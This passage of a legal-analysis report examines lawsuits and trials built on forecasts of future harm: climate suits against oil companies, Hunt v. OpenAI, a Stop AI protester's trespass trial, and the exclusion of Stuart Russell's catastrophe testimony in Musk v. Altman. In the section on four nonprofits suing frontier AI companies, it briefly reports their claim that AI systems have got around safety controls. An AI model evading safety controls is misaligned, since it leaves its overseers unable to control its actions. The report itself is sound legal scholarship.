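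The deception claims also draw on projections the companies made themselves. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes (2023), in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, examined forecasts that the company's scientists reported between 1977 and 2003 and found that 63 to 83 percent accurately predicted later warming. A city could use such forecasts to show what the company knew without having to prove how high the sea will be in 2100. It would still need a current projection to calculate what the company owes.

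### A science lesson instead of a trial

A tutorial is the closest any of these suits has come to a hearing on the science. Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, was hearing suits in which San Francisco and Oakland asked five oil companies to pay into a fund for sea walls. In March 2018 he sent both sides a list of basic questions, including what caused the ice ages and what ended them, and invited them to answer in open court.

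Three scientists presented for the cities. Chevron's lawyer, Theodore Boutrous, drew his presentation largely from the IPCC's reports, and the other four companies did not present. Boutrous told the judge, "There's no debate about climate science," and argued in Chevron's defence that the emissions came from the way people use fuel, not from the companies that produce it.

Nobody at the tutorial testified under oath or faced cross-examination, and Alsup did not rule on whether any expert's method was reliable. The concession was about what caused warming, not what it would cost San Francisco. Three months later Alsup accepted the scientific consensus but dismissed the suits, because he thought the problem needed a broader solution than a judge or jury could provide. In 2020 an appeals court threw out his judgment and told him to reconsider whether the cases belonged in federal court.

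### Years of argument over which court and which law

Most of the time since the suits were filed has gone to arguing over whether state or federal courts should hear them. In *American Electric Power*, the Supreme Court ruled out federal nuisance claims against carbon emitters but left open whether state law allowed them. So most of the governments sued in state courts, and the companies tried to move the cases to federal courts, where they expected to win. Boulder's suit was not cleared to proceed in state court until 2023.

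The companies then argued that federal law overrides the state claims. Fawbush recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Will Hear Arguments in Boulder Climate Change Accountability Suit* that the Colorado Supreme Court rejected this argument in May 2025 and let the suit go on. A judge ruling on a request to dismiss a suit takes the facts in the complaint as true, so Boulder's projections are still only allegations after eight years of litigation.

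In February 2026, the US Supreme Court agreed to hear *Suncor v. Boulder County*. It had turned down five earlier requests from the industry and its allies, according to *The Supreme Court will hear a climate deception case against Big Oil* (2026) by the Center for Climate Integrity, a campaign group that supports the suits. Ballotpedia's *Suncor Energy Inc. v. County Commissioners of Boulder County* lists the two questions before the justices: whether federal law rules out state claims for injuries from the effects of greenhouse gases on the global climate, and whether the Court has the power to decide the case at this stage.

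The justices heard argument on 5 October 2026. *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that several of them doubted the companies' broadest theory, that the structure of the Constitution bars a state from applying its law to pollution from elsewhere. Chief Justice Roberts, who had dissented in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, said that people can often sue in their own state over conduct that does harm in many states. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the companies' theory came close to a question of causation, which a state court could examine by finding facts. But Justice Brett Kavanaugh said Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" limiting what states can do about pollution from other states.

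Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, told the justices that the case was about deception, not emissions. That argument helps Boulder with the precedents on pollution but may hurt it later. If the wrong was misleading the public, Boulder has to show how much less fuel people would have burned had the companies been candid, which a climate model can't estimate.

Several justices asked whether the Court should hear the case yet, since it normally waits for a final judgment from the state courts. Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked how the lawsuit had injured the companies so far, and their lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, acknowledged that the only harm was legal fees.

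A decision is several months away, according to KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). Justice Alito is not taking part, according to the Climate Litigation Database, so the vote could tie four to four. A tie would leave the Colorado ruling in place without setting a precedent, as in 2011. Boulder can also continue its suit in Colorado if the Court decides that it lacks jurisdiction. A broad win for the companies would probably end most of the other suits too, before any judge had ruled on a projection.

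### The federal government's own fear of future harm

On 30 April 2025 the Justice Department sued Hawaii and Michigan to block their planned suits against oil companies, arguing that such cases would intrude on federal powers and burden energy production. Hawaii sued the companies the next day. In 2026 federal judges dismissed the department's cases against both states, and the Hawaii court described the government's claimed injury as an abstract future harm.

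The department relied on a speculative chain of events, the same mistake it usually accuses climate plaintiffs of making. For Hawaii's suit to raise the cost of energy, the state would have to win, the companies would have to pay a large sum, and they would have to change their production or prices as a result. Each step depends on decisions that other people have not yet made, as in *Clapper*. The same year, the government persuaded the Ninth Circuit that the young plaintiffs in *Lighthiser* had relied on links that were "too speculative".

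### The emissions path behind the estimates

If one of these suits reaches trial, the companies are likely to attack the emissions scenario behind the damage estimates. Many published estimates use RCP 8.5, the highest emissions scenario in the IPCC's fifth assessment. In that scenario, greenhouse gases would trap an extra 8.5 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface by 2100.

Hawaii's planners, for example, assumed in the state's official 2017 study of its coast that the sea would rise 3.2 feet by 2100, the top of the IPCC's likely range under the RCP 8.5 emissions path. They estimated that the rise would flood land and buildings worth more than $19 billion. The same year, Solomon Hsiang and colleagues estimated economic damage for every county in the United States. They projected that the poorest third of counties would probably lose between 2 and 20 percent of their income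 by the end of the century under RCP 8.5, which they called "business as usual". The Montana Supreme Court used the same label in *Held*.

Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who designed the high-emissions path RCP8.5, described it in 2011 as a world with a large population, slow growth in incomes, slow technical progress and no climate policy. They did not describe it as the likely future. Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues warned readers not to treat any of the paths as forecasts in an overview published that year. They also noted that emissions in most scenarios without climate policy ended the century closer to the next path down, RCP6.0.

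RCP 8.5, a high-emissions path, was still often called "business as usual." Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to the label in *Nature* in 2020, writing that the path would need a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100 and that existing policies pointed to about three degrees of warming. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended the path a few months later, finding that global cumulative carbon dioxide emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1 percent of it. They argued that it was still the best match up to the middle of the century. Hausfather and Peters replied that the match depended on high estimates of emissions from land use, and that energy forecasters expected much less carbon from fossil fuels.

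The critics have the stronger argument about the end of the century. Van Vuuren and colleagues, in their paper setting out scenarios for the next generation of climate models, conclude that emissions as high as the top path are now implausible because renewable energy has become much cheaper and governments have adopted climate policies. But damage could still be very high on a lower path if the climate is highly sensitive to greenhouse gases or ice sheets collapse early. An expert can fairly present 3.2 feet of sea level rise as a risk, provided she doesn't call it the expected result.

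The paths differ little before about 2050, so losing RCP 8.5 would barely change a city's damage estimate for the next 25 years, but it would change an estimate for 2100 much more. A planner choosing the height of a road has good reason to allow for a bad case, because a road that floods costs more than one built slightly too high. A city seeking damages normally has to show what will probably happen, so it can't just use the planners' figures.

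Using a high-emissions path causes another difficulty, whichever path the world follows, because the cities are suing over fuel that the companies have already sold. Suppose a wall against three feet of sea level rise costs $300 million, a wall against one foot costs $80 million, and past emissions account for only the first foot. The companies will say that the other $220 million depends on fuel that nobody has burned yet. The city's best reply is that it makes no sense to build a one-foot wall and then replace it, but a jury would still have to divide the cost between past and future emissions. Hsiang and colleagues offer a partial solution, because they also estimate that each degree Celsius of warming costs about 1.2 percent of national income. A court could apply that rate to the warming it found the defendants responsible for.

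### A chapter for judges, and five weeks in print

Most judges have no training in any of this. Since 1994, the Federal Judicial Center, the education and research agency of the federal courts, has produced the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* to help them apply *Daubert*. The Center published the fourth edition with the National Academies on 31 December 2025. It was the first to include a chapter on climate science, the *Reference Guide*, which described the IPCC's five emissions scenarios. Jessica Wentz, a legal scholar at Columbia University, and Radley Horton, a climate scientist there, wrote the chapter. Wentz also made the calculation of heat exposure that the Environmental Defense Fund used against the EPA.

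On 29 January 2026 the attorneys general of 27 states, led by West Virginia's John McCuskey, asked the Center to withdraw the chapter. On 6 February Judge Robin Rosenberg, the Center's director, replied that the Center had "omitted" the chapter but gave no reason. McCuskey thanked her in a letter (West Virginia Attorney General, 2026) but complained that the National Academies still had the chapter on their website. Two days later 21 of the attorneys general, led by Montana's Austin Knudsen, wrote to the Academies. Knudsen's office had defended Montana in *Held*.

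For almost six months, the Academies resisted calls to withdraw the chapter. In April the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which wanted it withdrawn, reported that the Academies' president had told the *Wall Street Journal* they would not disavow it. In July President Trump called the Academies' climate manuals "fraudulent" and ordered the officials who can bar organizations from federal contracts and grants to look into the matter. On 7 August the Academies took the chapter down while they reviewed how it came about. They wrote in *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) that the review did not concern "the validity of climate science".

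*Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) describes the dispute as part of a wider effort by allies of the fossil fuel industry to undermine research on how climate change worsens disasters before plaintiffs can use it in court. The Academies reversed course while their funding was under threat, which suggests that pressure had something to do with it. But the critics' complaints still need an answer, because some of them were sound.

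### The lawyer who was not an author

The most serious complaint concerns Michael Burger, who directs Columbia's climate law centre and works with Sher Edling, the law firm that represents most of the cities and counties suing the oil companies. In September 2026 the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee published emails about his part in the chapter. *"Behind the Scenes" at the National Academies* (Pielke, 2026) goes through them. Roger Pielke Jr. has long criticized researchers' use of the highest emissions path and is not neutral, but the emails concern a narrow question of fact.

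In December 2022 an adviser at the Academies invited Burger to write the chapter and suggested basing it on his 2020 law review article with Wentz and Horton. Burger accepted and disclosed that he represented governments in climate suits. In March 2023 the Center told all three that the committee overseeing the manual thought it "inadvisable" for Burger to be an author. He kept contributing to the drafts, as he put it, "behind the scenes".

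Pielke calls the result ghost authorship and calculates that more than 40 percent of the text on extreme event attribution came from the 2020 article. The overlap alone is weak evidence of ghost authorship, since Wentz and Horton were among that article's authors and the chapter cites it in a footnote. Burger's continued involvement is harder to excuse, because the committee had excluded him to protect the chapter's reputation for objectivity. A judge reading the chapter had no way to know that a lawyer for one side had helped with the drafts, whereas an expert witness with the same ties would have had to answer questions about them.

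The committee had also told Wentz and Horton that judges consult the manual "for the science not the law", and that bias was most likely where the chapter discussed legal questions. The finished chapter has a section on legal applications. Wentz and Horton (2026), in *Authors' Defense of the "Reference Guide on Climate Science"*, reply that they added the section after discussing the chapter's scope with the editors and revised it in response to the committee's comments. If so, the editors share responsibility for the section, though leaving it out would still have been safer.

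### Were contested matters stated as settled?

The attorneys general also objected that the chapter presented disputed science as fact. They cited its statements that people have "unequivocally" warmed the climate, that human influence is "extremely likely" to be driving ocean warming, and that scientists are "virtually certain" that the oceans are becoming more acidic.

Wentz and Horton answer that all three are findings of the IPCC, and that they treated only the human cause of warming as settled. They know of no active American case in which a party disputes that cause, and they cite Boutrous's statement to Alsup as evidence that an oil company does not dispute it. They counted at least 48 American judicial opinions that cite the IPCC and found none that doubts its credibility on climate science. The reply is convincing, because "virtually certain" is a term from the IPCC's probability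 scale, from which a judge can learn how much doubt remains.

The attorneys general had a stronger argument about causation. The chapter suggests three things a judge could consider when deciding whether an expert may infer a local effect from a regional trend: whether scientists have observed a widespread pattern and attributed it to climate change, whether the effect varies too much from place to place, and whether the expert is applying the pattern to a particular locality. The attorneys general called this a "decision tree" for the main issue in the damages suits. Wentz and Horton correctly point out that they wrote "could", that the list is not complete, and that the federal courts rarely hear such suits. But the point most likely to decide Boulder's case is whether a regional trend explains a local loss, and a judge with no other guide could easily treat the three questions as a test.

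Critics also complained that the chapter ignored the Energy Department's Climate Working Group, the panel whose report the EPA later dropped. This is the weakest objection, since the group's draft had no peer review before publication. House Republicans claimed that the chapter, too, lacked independent review by scientists with differing views. Mogensen reports in *Top U.S. science advisory body removes climate chapter from judge's manual* that, according to Wentz and Horton, outside scientists and judges reviewed it, along with staff at the Academies and the Center.

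A forensic accountant writing in the National Law Review argued that the chapter would fail the *Daubert* standards that the manual explains. That seems wrong about the science, most of which repeats findings that appeal courts have relied on for years. A better criticism is that nobody can cross-examine a manual, and a judge may read it alone before hearing either side. Its authors therefore need to be more careful about their ties than a witness does.

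The Center removed the whole chapter, including the explanation of the greenhouse effect, although it could have answered that criticism by disclosing Burger's part or cutting only the legal section. The manual still has a general chapter on how science works, which advises judges to ask how representative each expert's view is of the scientific community. Judges who received the original edition can still use the climate chapter, because the Center is not recalling those copies.

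Justice Elena Kagan, who wrote the manual's foreword, testified in July that she had not read the climate chapter (Clark 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). Conservative groups had called for an inquiry into whether it was unethical for her to write the foreword when *Suncor* was about to come before her.

In August a spokesperson for the Academies expected the review to finish by the autumn, but on 15 October the National Academy of Sciences announced only that the review had begun.

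## Hunt v. OpenAI and the Stop AI trial: claims of future AI harm as grounds to sue or to break the law

The American cities suing oil companies can draw on decades of published climate projections, though no jury has heard them yet. People who went to court over the future dangers of AI in 2025 and 2026 had far less evidence to draw on. A lawyer in Hawaii sued OpenAI to prevent harm he expected from its products. A retired teacher in San Francisco stood trial for blocking the company's door and planned to argue that the danger excused her.

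### A request to keep ChatGPT out of Hawaii

Tamlyn Hunt, a lawyer who campaigns for AI safety, sued OpenAI in May 2025 and represented himself. He asked the federal court in Honolulu to bar the company from offering its products in Hawaii until it could show "comprehensive safety measures". He mostly brought ordinary state-law claims, such as public nuisance and defective design.

Judge Jill Otake of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii summarized Hunt's allegations in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025). Hunt cited warnings by AI experts and industry leaders, including OpenAI's own, and economic analyses suggesting that many professional jobs in Hawaii could disappear. He also complained that OpenAI had dropped guardrails against misinformation that April. Otake's summary includes no estimate of how likely any of these harms was, when it would come, or how much of it OpenAI would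 cause. MacCracken's declaration for Massachusetts had at least given a range in centimetres, a date and the emissions assumed.

Otake dismissed the case in September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing. She took his allegations as true but found that they described only possible harms. She quoted eight paragraphs of the complaint and emphasized the hedges: jobs "could face" disruption, AI systems "may misappropriate" Hawaiian culture, and they "might impact" defence infrastructure. Citing *Clapper*, she held that none of these harms was "certainly impending" and that they depended on "a highly attenuated chain of possibilities".

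Hedged wording is a poor test by itself, because any honest forecaster hedges. But a reader can look up the probability behind the IPCC's "likely", whereas Hunt gave Otake no way to tell whether the risk was 1 percent or 60 percent. Otake did not discuss the alternative "substantial risk" standard. It probably would not have helped Hunt, since nobody can say whether a risk of unknown size is substantial.

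Hunt also had to show that the harm would affect him in particular. The risks he described would threaten everyone in Hawaii, so he pointed to his expertise and years of advocacy, which he said were enough under Hawaii Supreme Court decisions. Otake answered that federal courts are stricter and that expertise is not an injury. She cited *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), in which a computer specialist sued over the danger of the Pentagon's missile-warning computers starting a nuclear war by mistake. The Ninth Circuit called the specialist's professional insight "irrelevant" and said he needed a personal stake.

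She also quoted an earlier case, *Cousart v. OpenAI*, in which a federal judge in northern California dismissed a complaint about AI's risks to humanity in May 2024. The judge accepted that AI "may well give rise to grave concerns for society", but told the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

A plaintiff with a smaller claim, such as a Honolulu interpreter who had lost contracts to ChatGPT, could more easily show a personal injury. But she would have no reason to present a forecast of catastrophe, and rival chatbots might keep taking her work even if she won.

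### The other companies

That last problem also counted against Hunt. OpenAI did not appear to dispute that AI carries risks. It argued that a ban on its products would leave other companies free to offer similar ones in Hawaii, and Otake agreed. Hunt replied that OpenAI dominated the market, and he cited *Massachusetts v. EPA* to argue that relief against a major contributor is enough. Otake found that case "easily distinguishable" because no statute gave Hunt a procedural right like the one Massachusetts had.

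If OpenAI was as dominant as Hunt claimed, its share of AI was much larger than American transport's share of world emissions. But warming depends on total emissions, so any cut reduces it, whereas one company's dangerous system might be enough to cause a catastrophe. Suppose five companies each had an independent 2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance would be about 9.6 percent, and permanently stopping one company would lower it to about 7.8 percent. If a rival built the same system a few months later, though, the ban would only have delayed the danger. The order Hunt wanted would have achieved even less, because it covered only sales in Hawaii and left OpenAI free to develop any system in California.

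OpenAI had also argued that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the President. Hunt wrote in Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* that he was not comfortable leaving the decision to either. Otake did not rule on OpenAI's argument.

She allowed Hunt to amend most of his complaint, but not the claim based on Hawaii's public trust doctrine, which requires the state and its agencies to protect natural resources. The doctrine doesn't bind OpenAI because it is a private company. This also weakened Hunt's argument, reported in MLex's *OpenAI's motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments should be denied* (2025), that the 2024 Nāwahine settlement supplied "the exact legal framework" for his case. That settlement resolved a climate change lawsuit by young people against Hawaii's transport department, and it binds only the parties who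 signed it.

Hunt filed a new complaint in October 2025 and again asked for an injunction. On 9 October the court ordered OpenAI to respond, according to *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025). A week later, *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025) described the company's response, which repeated that possible future harms are not an injury and that an injunction would not cure them. Published reports do not show whether the court ruled on the new complaint or the injunction.

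### A state and four nonprofits

Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suing to prevent an AI disaster. Two cases from the autumn of 2026 avoid some of Hunt's difficulties. In one, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing a "reckless, unacceptably risky product" without safeguards approved by a third party, according to Slashdot's *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development* (2026). A state can often sue to protect its whole population, so it is less likely to lose on the ground that everyone shares the danger.

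On 12 November four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, seeking a freeze on the most advanced AI because of cyberattacks and catastrophic risks (Nagle 2026, *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development*). They filed in a California state court, which does not have to apply the federal standing test. Suing five companies together also answers much of the objection about rivals, except for those abroad. But the defendants may try to move the case to federal court, as the oil companies did.

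The nonprofits also cite past incidents. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, finds credible evidence in their complaint that AI systems have got around safety controls, but considers the claims about existential threats speculative. These plaintiffs most need a forecast to get from small failures to a catastrophe, just as Hansen needed one to get from ancient sea levels to this century's.

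### A chained door on a Saturday

Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent international ban on AI development, had already chosen to break the law. In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organizer wrote that members would block the company's gate, accept arrest, and then "go to trial and plead the Necessity Defense". Necessity excuses a person who commits a crime to prevent a greater harm.

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI went to OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. Guido Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", then chained the front door shut. Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught at City College of San Francisco for about forty years, sat in front of the door with others. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that the offices were closed that day. Police told the protesters they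 could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but the protesters refused, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*.

Kaufmyn told reporters that she saw "a credible risk of human extinction within the next one to three years". The group also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, who has spoken of a 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out". Both forecasts are incomplete because Kaufmyn gave no probability and the group quotes Hinton's without a time frame.

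Her side also wanted evidence from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who has described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". Someone from the defence team served him with a subpoena on stage at a theatre, but a judge quashed it in December 2025. Altman's testimony could have shown that the company took the danger seriously, but a chief executive's opinion has no error rate or track record, so it would have added little to the estimate itself.

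### How climate protesters have used the defence

The necessity defence varies by state, but a defendant generally has to show that the harm was imminent and worse than the crime, that the crime had a reasonable prospect of preventing it, and that no reasonable legal alternative existed. A judge who sees too little evidence on any of these points can keep the defence from the jury.

Climate protesters who claim necessity can easily show that a ruined climate is worse than a trespass, but most fail to show that the harm is imminent or that they had no legal alternative. The damage builds up over decades, and a judge can nearly always name a lawful alternative, such as lobbying. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which concerned a protest against American policy in El Salvador, the Ninth Circuit held that people who break one law to protest against a different policy can never claim necessity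 in federal court, partly because they can always petition Congress.

State judges have been more willing to listen. In 2014 five activists, the Delta 5, blocked an oil train in Everett, Washington. In an unusual decision, Judge Anthony Howard allowed a necessity defence, but he appeared to withdraw it from the jury about a week later (Common Dreams, 2016). The jury convicted the activists of trespass.

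The leading case is also from Washington. George Taylor, a clergyman, stood on railway tracks to protest trains carrying coal and oil and refused to leave. Prosecutors charged him with trespass and obstructing a train. He offered three experts as witnesses. *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court*, Past Paper Hero's case summary for students, lists their subjects as climate risks, the effectiveness of nonviolent civil disobedience, and the dangers of moving oil and coal by rail. The trial judge allowed Taylor to plead necessity, but a higher court reversed the decision. In 2020 the Washington Court of Appeals sided with the prosecutor in *State of Washington v. Spokane County Dist. Court*, citing rulings elsewhere that people engaged in civil disobedience cannot plead necessity.

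In July 2021 the Washington Supreme Court disagreed. Its opinion in *State of Washington ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* begins with Taylor's long record of lawful effort, including protests, appeals to legislators and ballot initiatives. According to the Climate Litigation Database, the court found that Taylor had offered enough evidence for a jury to decide whether he had a reasonable legal alternative. His years of failed attempts made that a real question. The justices did not decide whether climate change justified his trespass, and their ruling binds only Washington's courts.

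A climate scientist can testify that the danger is real, but a protester also needs evidence that standing on a railway track helps reduce it, which is the second expert's subject. It is at least as hard to show that sitting outside a software company reduces the danger from AI.

### What the San Francisco jury heard

When Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026, her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, planned to argue necessity but did not yet have the judge's permission, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. In June the jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse.

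Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and expert on AI risk, testified at the San Francisco trial. Kaufmyn said the verdict surprised her "given the testimony we had from" him, Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported. Reports of the trial do not describe what he told the jury. The same year, the judge in *Musk v. Altman* kept him from discussing extinction, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios*.

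They also leave open whether the jury could acquit Kaufmyn on grounds of necessity. According to *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, the jurors were not persuaded that the fear justified breaking the law, which implies that they considered the defense. Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the local report of the sentence mentions necessity. Russell's appearance doesn't settle the matter, since the Delta 5 jury also heard a necessity case before the judge withdrew the defense.

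California law offers another possible reason for Russell's testimony. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, a state appeal court held in an animal rights case that an activist could not use the necessity defense because his actions were premeditated and not a response to an imminent emergency. But the court also held that he could tell the jury he honestly believed necessity made his conduct legal. Duane Morris' *California Court of Appeal Rejects "Necessity Defense" in Animal Rights Trespass Case* explains that some crimes require a specific intent, and an honest mistake about the law can show that the defendant lacked it. Trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, one of the charges against Kaufmyn, is such a crime. Russell's testimony could have helped to show that her fear was sincere, though no report says that Mishaan used this argument.

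Even if the jurors did weigh necessity, the verdict would be weak evidence about the forecast. They gave no reasons, and a juror who accepted everything Russell said could still have convicted Kaufmyn because she had lawful ways to protest.

Judge Michael Begert dismissed the business interference count because of free speech concerns, Mishaan said. Kaufmyn's sentence was 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about half, and fines that she could work off with 128 hours of community service. She also had to stay 20 yards away from OpenAI's headquarters. She began her jail term on 14 August 2026, and International Business Times UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) reported that she was believed to be the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest.

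### Extinction as an excuse

| What necessity generally requires | George Taylor | Wynd Kaufmyn |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent harm | Warming already under way, worsening over decades | Possible extinction in "one to three years", with no probability |
| A crime that could avert it | Trains cannot pass while he is on the track | Offices already closed for the weekend |
| No reasonable legal alternative | Years of protests, lobbying and ballot initiatives | A group founded in 2024 that was blocking doors by that October |

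In a necessity defence, imminent harm usually means an emergency that leaves no time to do anything but break the law. Kaufmyn's forecast looks more imminent than a projection of sea level in 2100, but even one year is long enough to lobby a legislature. Stop AI had also published its plan to get arrested and plead necessity, which made an emergency even harder to argue.

Comparing the harms doesn't help judges, because nearly any crime is a smaller evil than human extinction. If a sincere fear of extinction were enough, it would excuse burglary or arson as readily as a sit-in. Requiring that the harm be imminent and that the defendant had no legal alternative prevents this, which is a good reason for judges to apply both requirements strictly to forecasts of catastrophe. But a protester who accurately forecast a distant catastrophe would lose as well.

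From jail, Kaufmyn also gave reasons for the protest that did not depend on a forecast, telling Democracy Now! in *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* that AI was already taking jobs, feeding surveillance and causing suicides. Present harms would make imminence easier to argue, but chaining the door of an empty office would not have stopped them either.

Taylor had tried the lawful routes before he stepped onto the tracks. After her conviction, Kaufmyn said Stop AI was turning its attention to San Francisco's elected supervisors, because "they're the ones that need to stop those companies".

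## Musk v. Altman (2026): a judge rules on expert testimony about AI catastrophe

A few weeks before he testified for Kaufmyn, Stuart Russell testified in Oakland as a paid expert for Elon Musk. A federal judge had to decide whether jurors could hear Russell's opinion that AI might cause a catastrophe.

Musk co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and put $38 million into it in its first years. OpenAI later built a for-profit business. Musk sued in 2024, alleging that Sam Altman and another co-founder, Greg Brockman, had betrayed the charity and enriched themselves. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the defendants answered that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit forever and that Musk sued because he could not control it.

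The danger of AI was relevant to the case because of OpenAI's charitable purpose. Musk said he had wanted a counterweight to Google, which he did not trust to develop AI alone. His theory was that OpenAI existed to build a dangerous technology carefully, and that the pursuit of profit had made it careless. Jurors therefore needed some idea of why AI is dangerous, but they did not have to decide how likely a disaster was.

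### Four opinions

Before the trial, OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell's testimony. The company's lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "speculative" and "alarmist" in the request, which is quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on 25 March 2026 in *Pretrial Order No. 2*.

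| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's main objection | Could the jury hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is powerful and will transform society | Irrelevant, because he had not studied OpenAI's own safety practices | Yes |
| Without more work on understanding and controlling AI, it poses substantial risks | The same | Yes |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | Only his "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Yes |
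| Risks that nobody deals with could become catastrophic | Speculative, and based on other people's extinction estimates | No |

Gonzalez Rogers found Russell qualified to speak about AI's power, its risks and the incentives behind it, since he had studied the field for nearly fifty years. She thought his general opinions could help jurors decide whether OpenAI had broken its commitments by pursuing profit. She also saw no unfair prejudice, because Musk had started his own for-profit AI company. Presumably she meant that testimony about AI's dangers would reflect on Musk's business as much as on OpenAI's.

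The objection to Russell's opinion on incentives resembled the carmakers' objection to Hansen in Vermont, that an expert's word alone is not enough. The judge rejected it because of Russell's long experience and his work on AI policy, and because he had cited the huge sums private investors were putting into AI.

Russell's opinion on catastrophe was one cautious sentence: "Were the risks of AI not adequately addressed, they could become potentially catastrophic." It contains no probability, but his report cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer said Russell had put that chance at 1 to 3 percent a year for ten years, which compounds to 10 to 26 percent over the decade. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for themselves and their families, Local News Matters reported.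 Musk's lawyers replied that they were not quantifying the risk, and that Russell cited industry leaders' estimates only to support his view that the risk existed. They confirmed that he did not adopt the figures as his own.

That concession made the ruling easy. Hearsay is an out-of-court statement offered to prove what it asserts, and it is a problem because nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Gonzalez Rogers quoted a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision, *United States v. Shih*, under which an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay". She also relied on Federal Rule of Evidence 403, which lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as proof. She found that the danger did so "to the extent" that Russell's opinion relied on "unsupported assertions of such probabilities", and then excluded the whole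 opinion.

Jurors could still hear that AI poses substantial risks of misuse and malfunction. The judge did not find that AI is safe, or that no expert could ever estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

### Why borrowed numbers failed

Experts often rely on other people's work, as Barrett Rock did in Vermont, and federal rules allow this if other experts in the field would reasonably do the same. But other scientists could examine the methods behind Rock's models. Russell admitted under oath in December 2025 that he had much less to rely on. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* reports that when a lawyer asked whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on extinction, he called that "the right question". He said he could not tell where the widely quoted estimates came from. One of them, 25 percent, was its author's "best guess" as far as he knew.

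Gonzalez Rogers took the same approach to press articles elsewhere in the order. She barred testimony quoting a *Wall Street Journal* report on Altman's dismissal because none of the witnesses had written it. She allowed testimony about an article in *The Economist* by Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, because lawyers could question Toner and McCauley about their own words. Musk might have had a better chance of getting an extinction estimate before the jury if he had called someone who had made one, though that person would have had to defend it.

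The judge did not insist on precise science. Musk's damages expert, Paul Wazzan, estimated that Musk's contributions accounted for 50 to 75 percent of OpenAI's value, a share that cannot be measured experimentally. When OpenAI challenged his method, she said the question was not whether she agreed with him, and found that he had adequately explained the range, starting with Musk's share of the early funding. Russell could not have explained the extinction figures like this, because he did not know how they were produced.

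### The slide

Russell was due to testify on 30 April. That morning, before the jurors came in, OpenAI objected to a slide that mentioned the risk of a catastrophic event. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, argued that the March ruling barred only numerical estimates. The judge said that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

In NTD's account, Molo told the judge, "This is a real risk, we all could die." She replied that Musk was "creating a company that is in the exact same space". *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes her explanation: "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." She added that a federal court might hold such a trial one day.

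In March, the judge had objected to where the probabilities came from. In April, she objected to the subject itself, because she thought it would distract everyone from the charity claim. Better evidence for the probabilities would have met the first objection but not the second.

The jurors had already heard about extinction from Musk, who testified that AI "could also kill everyone" when explaining why he founded OpenAI. A party can describe his own motives without proving that his fears were well founded, but Russell would have told the jury, as an expert, that the fear was justified.

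Russell testified the following week, at a rate of $5,000 an hour. According to SecurityWeek's *Worries About AI’s Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*, he discussed racial and gender discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation, and chatbot users whose emotional attachment leads to psychosis. He also described a "winner take all" contest in which the first company to build AGI would gain a growing lead over everyone else.

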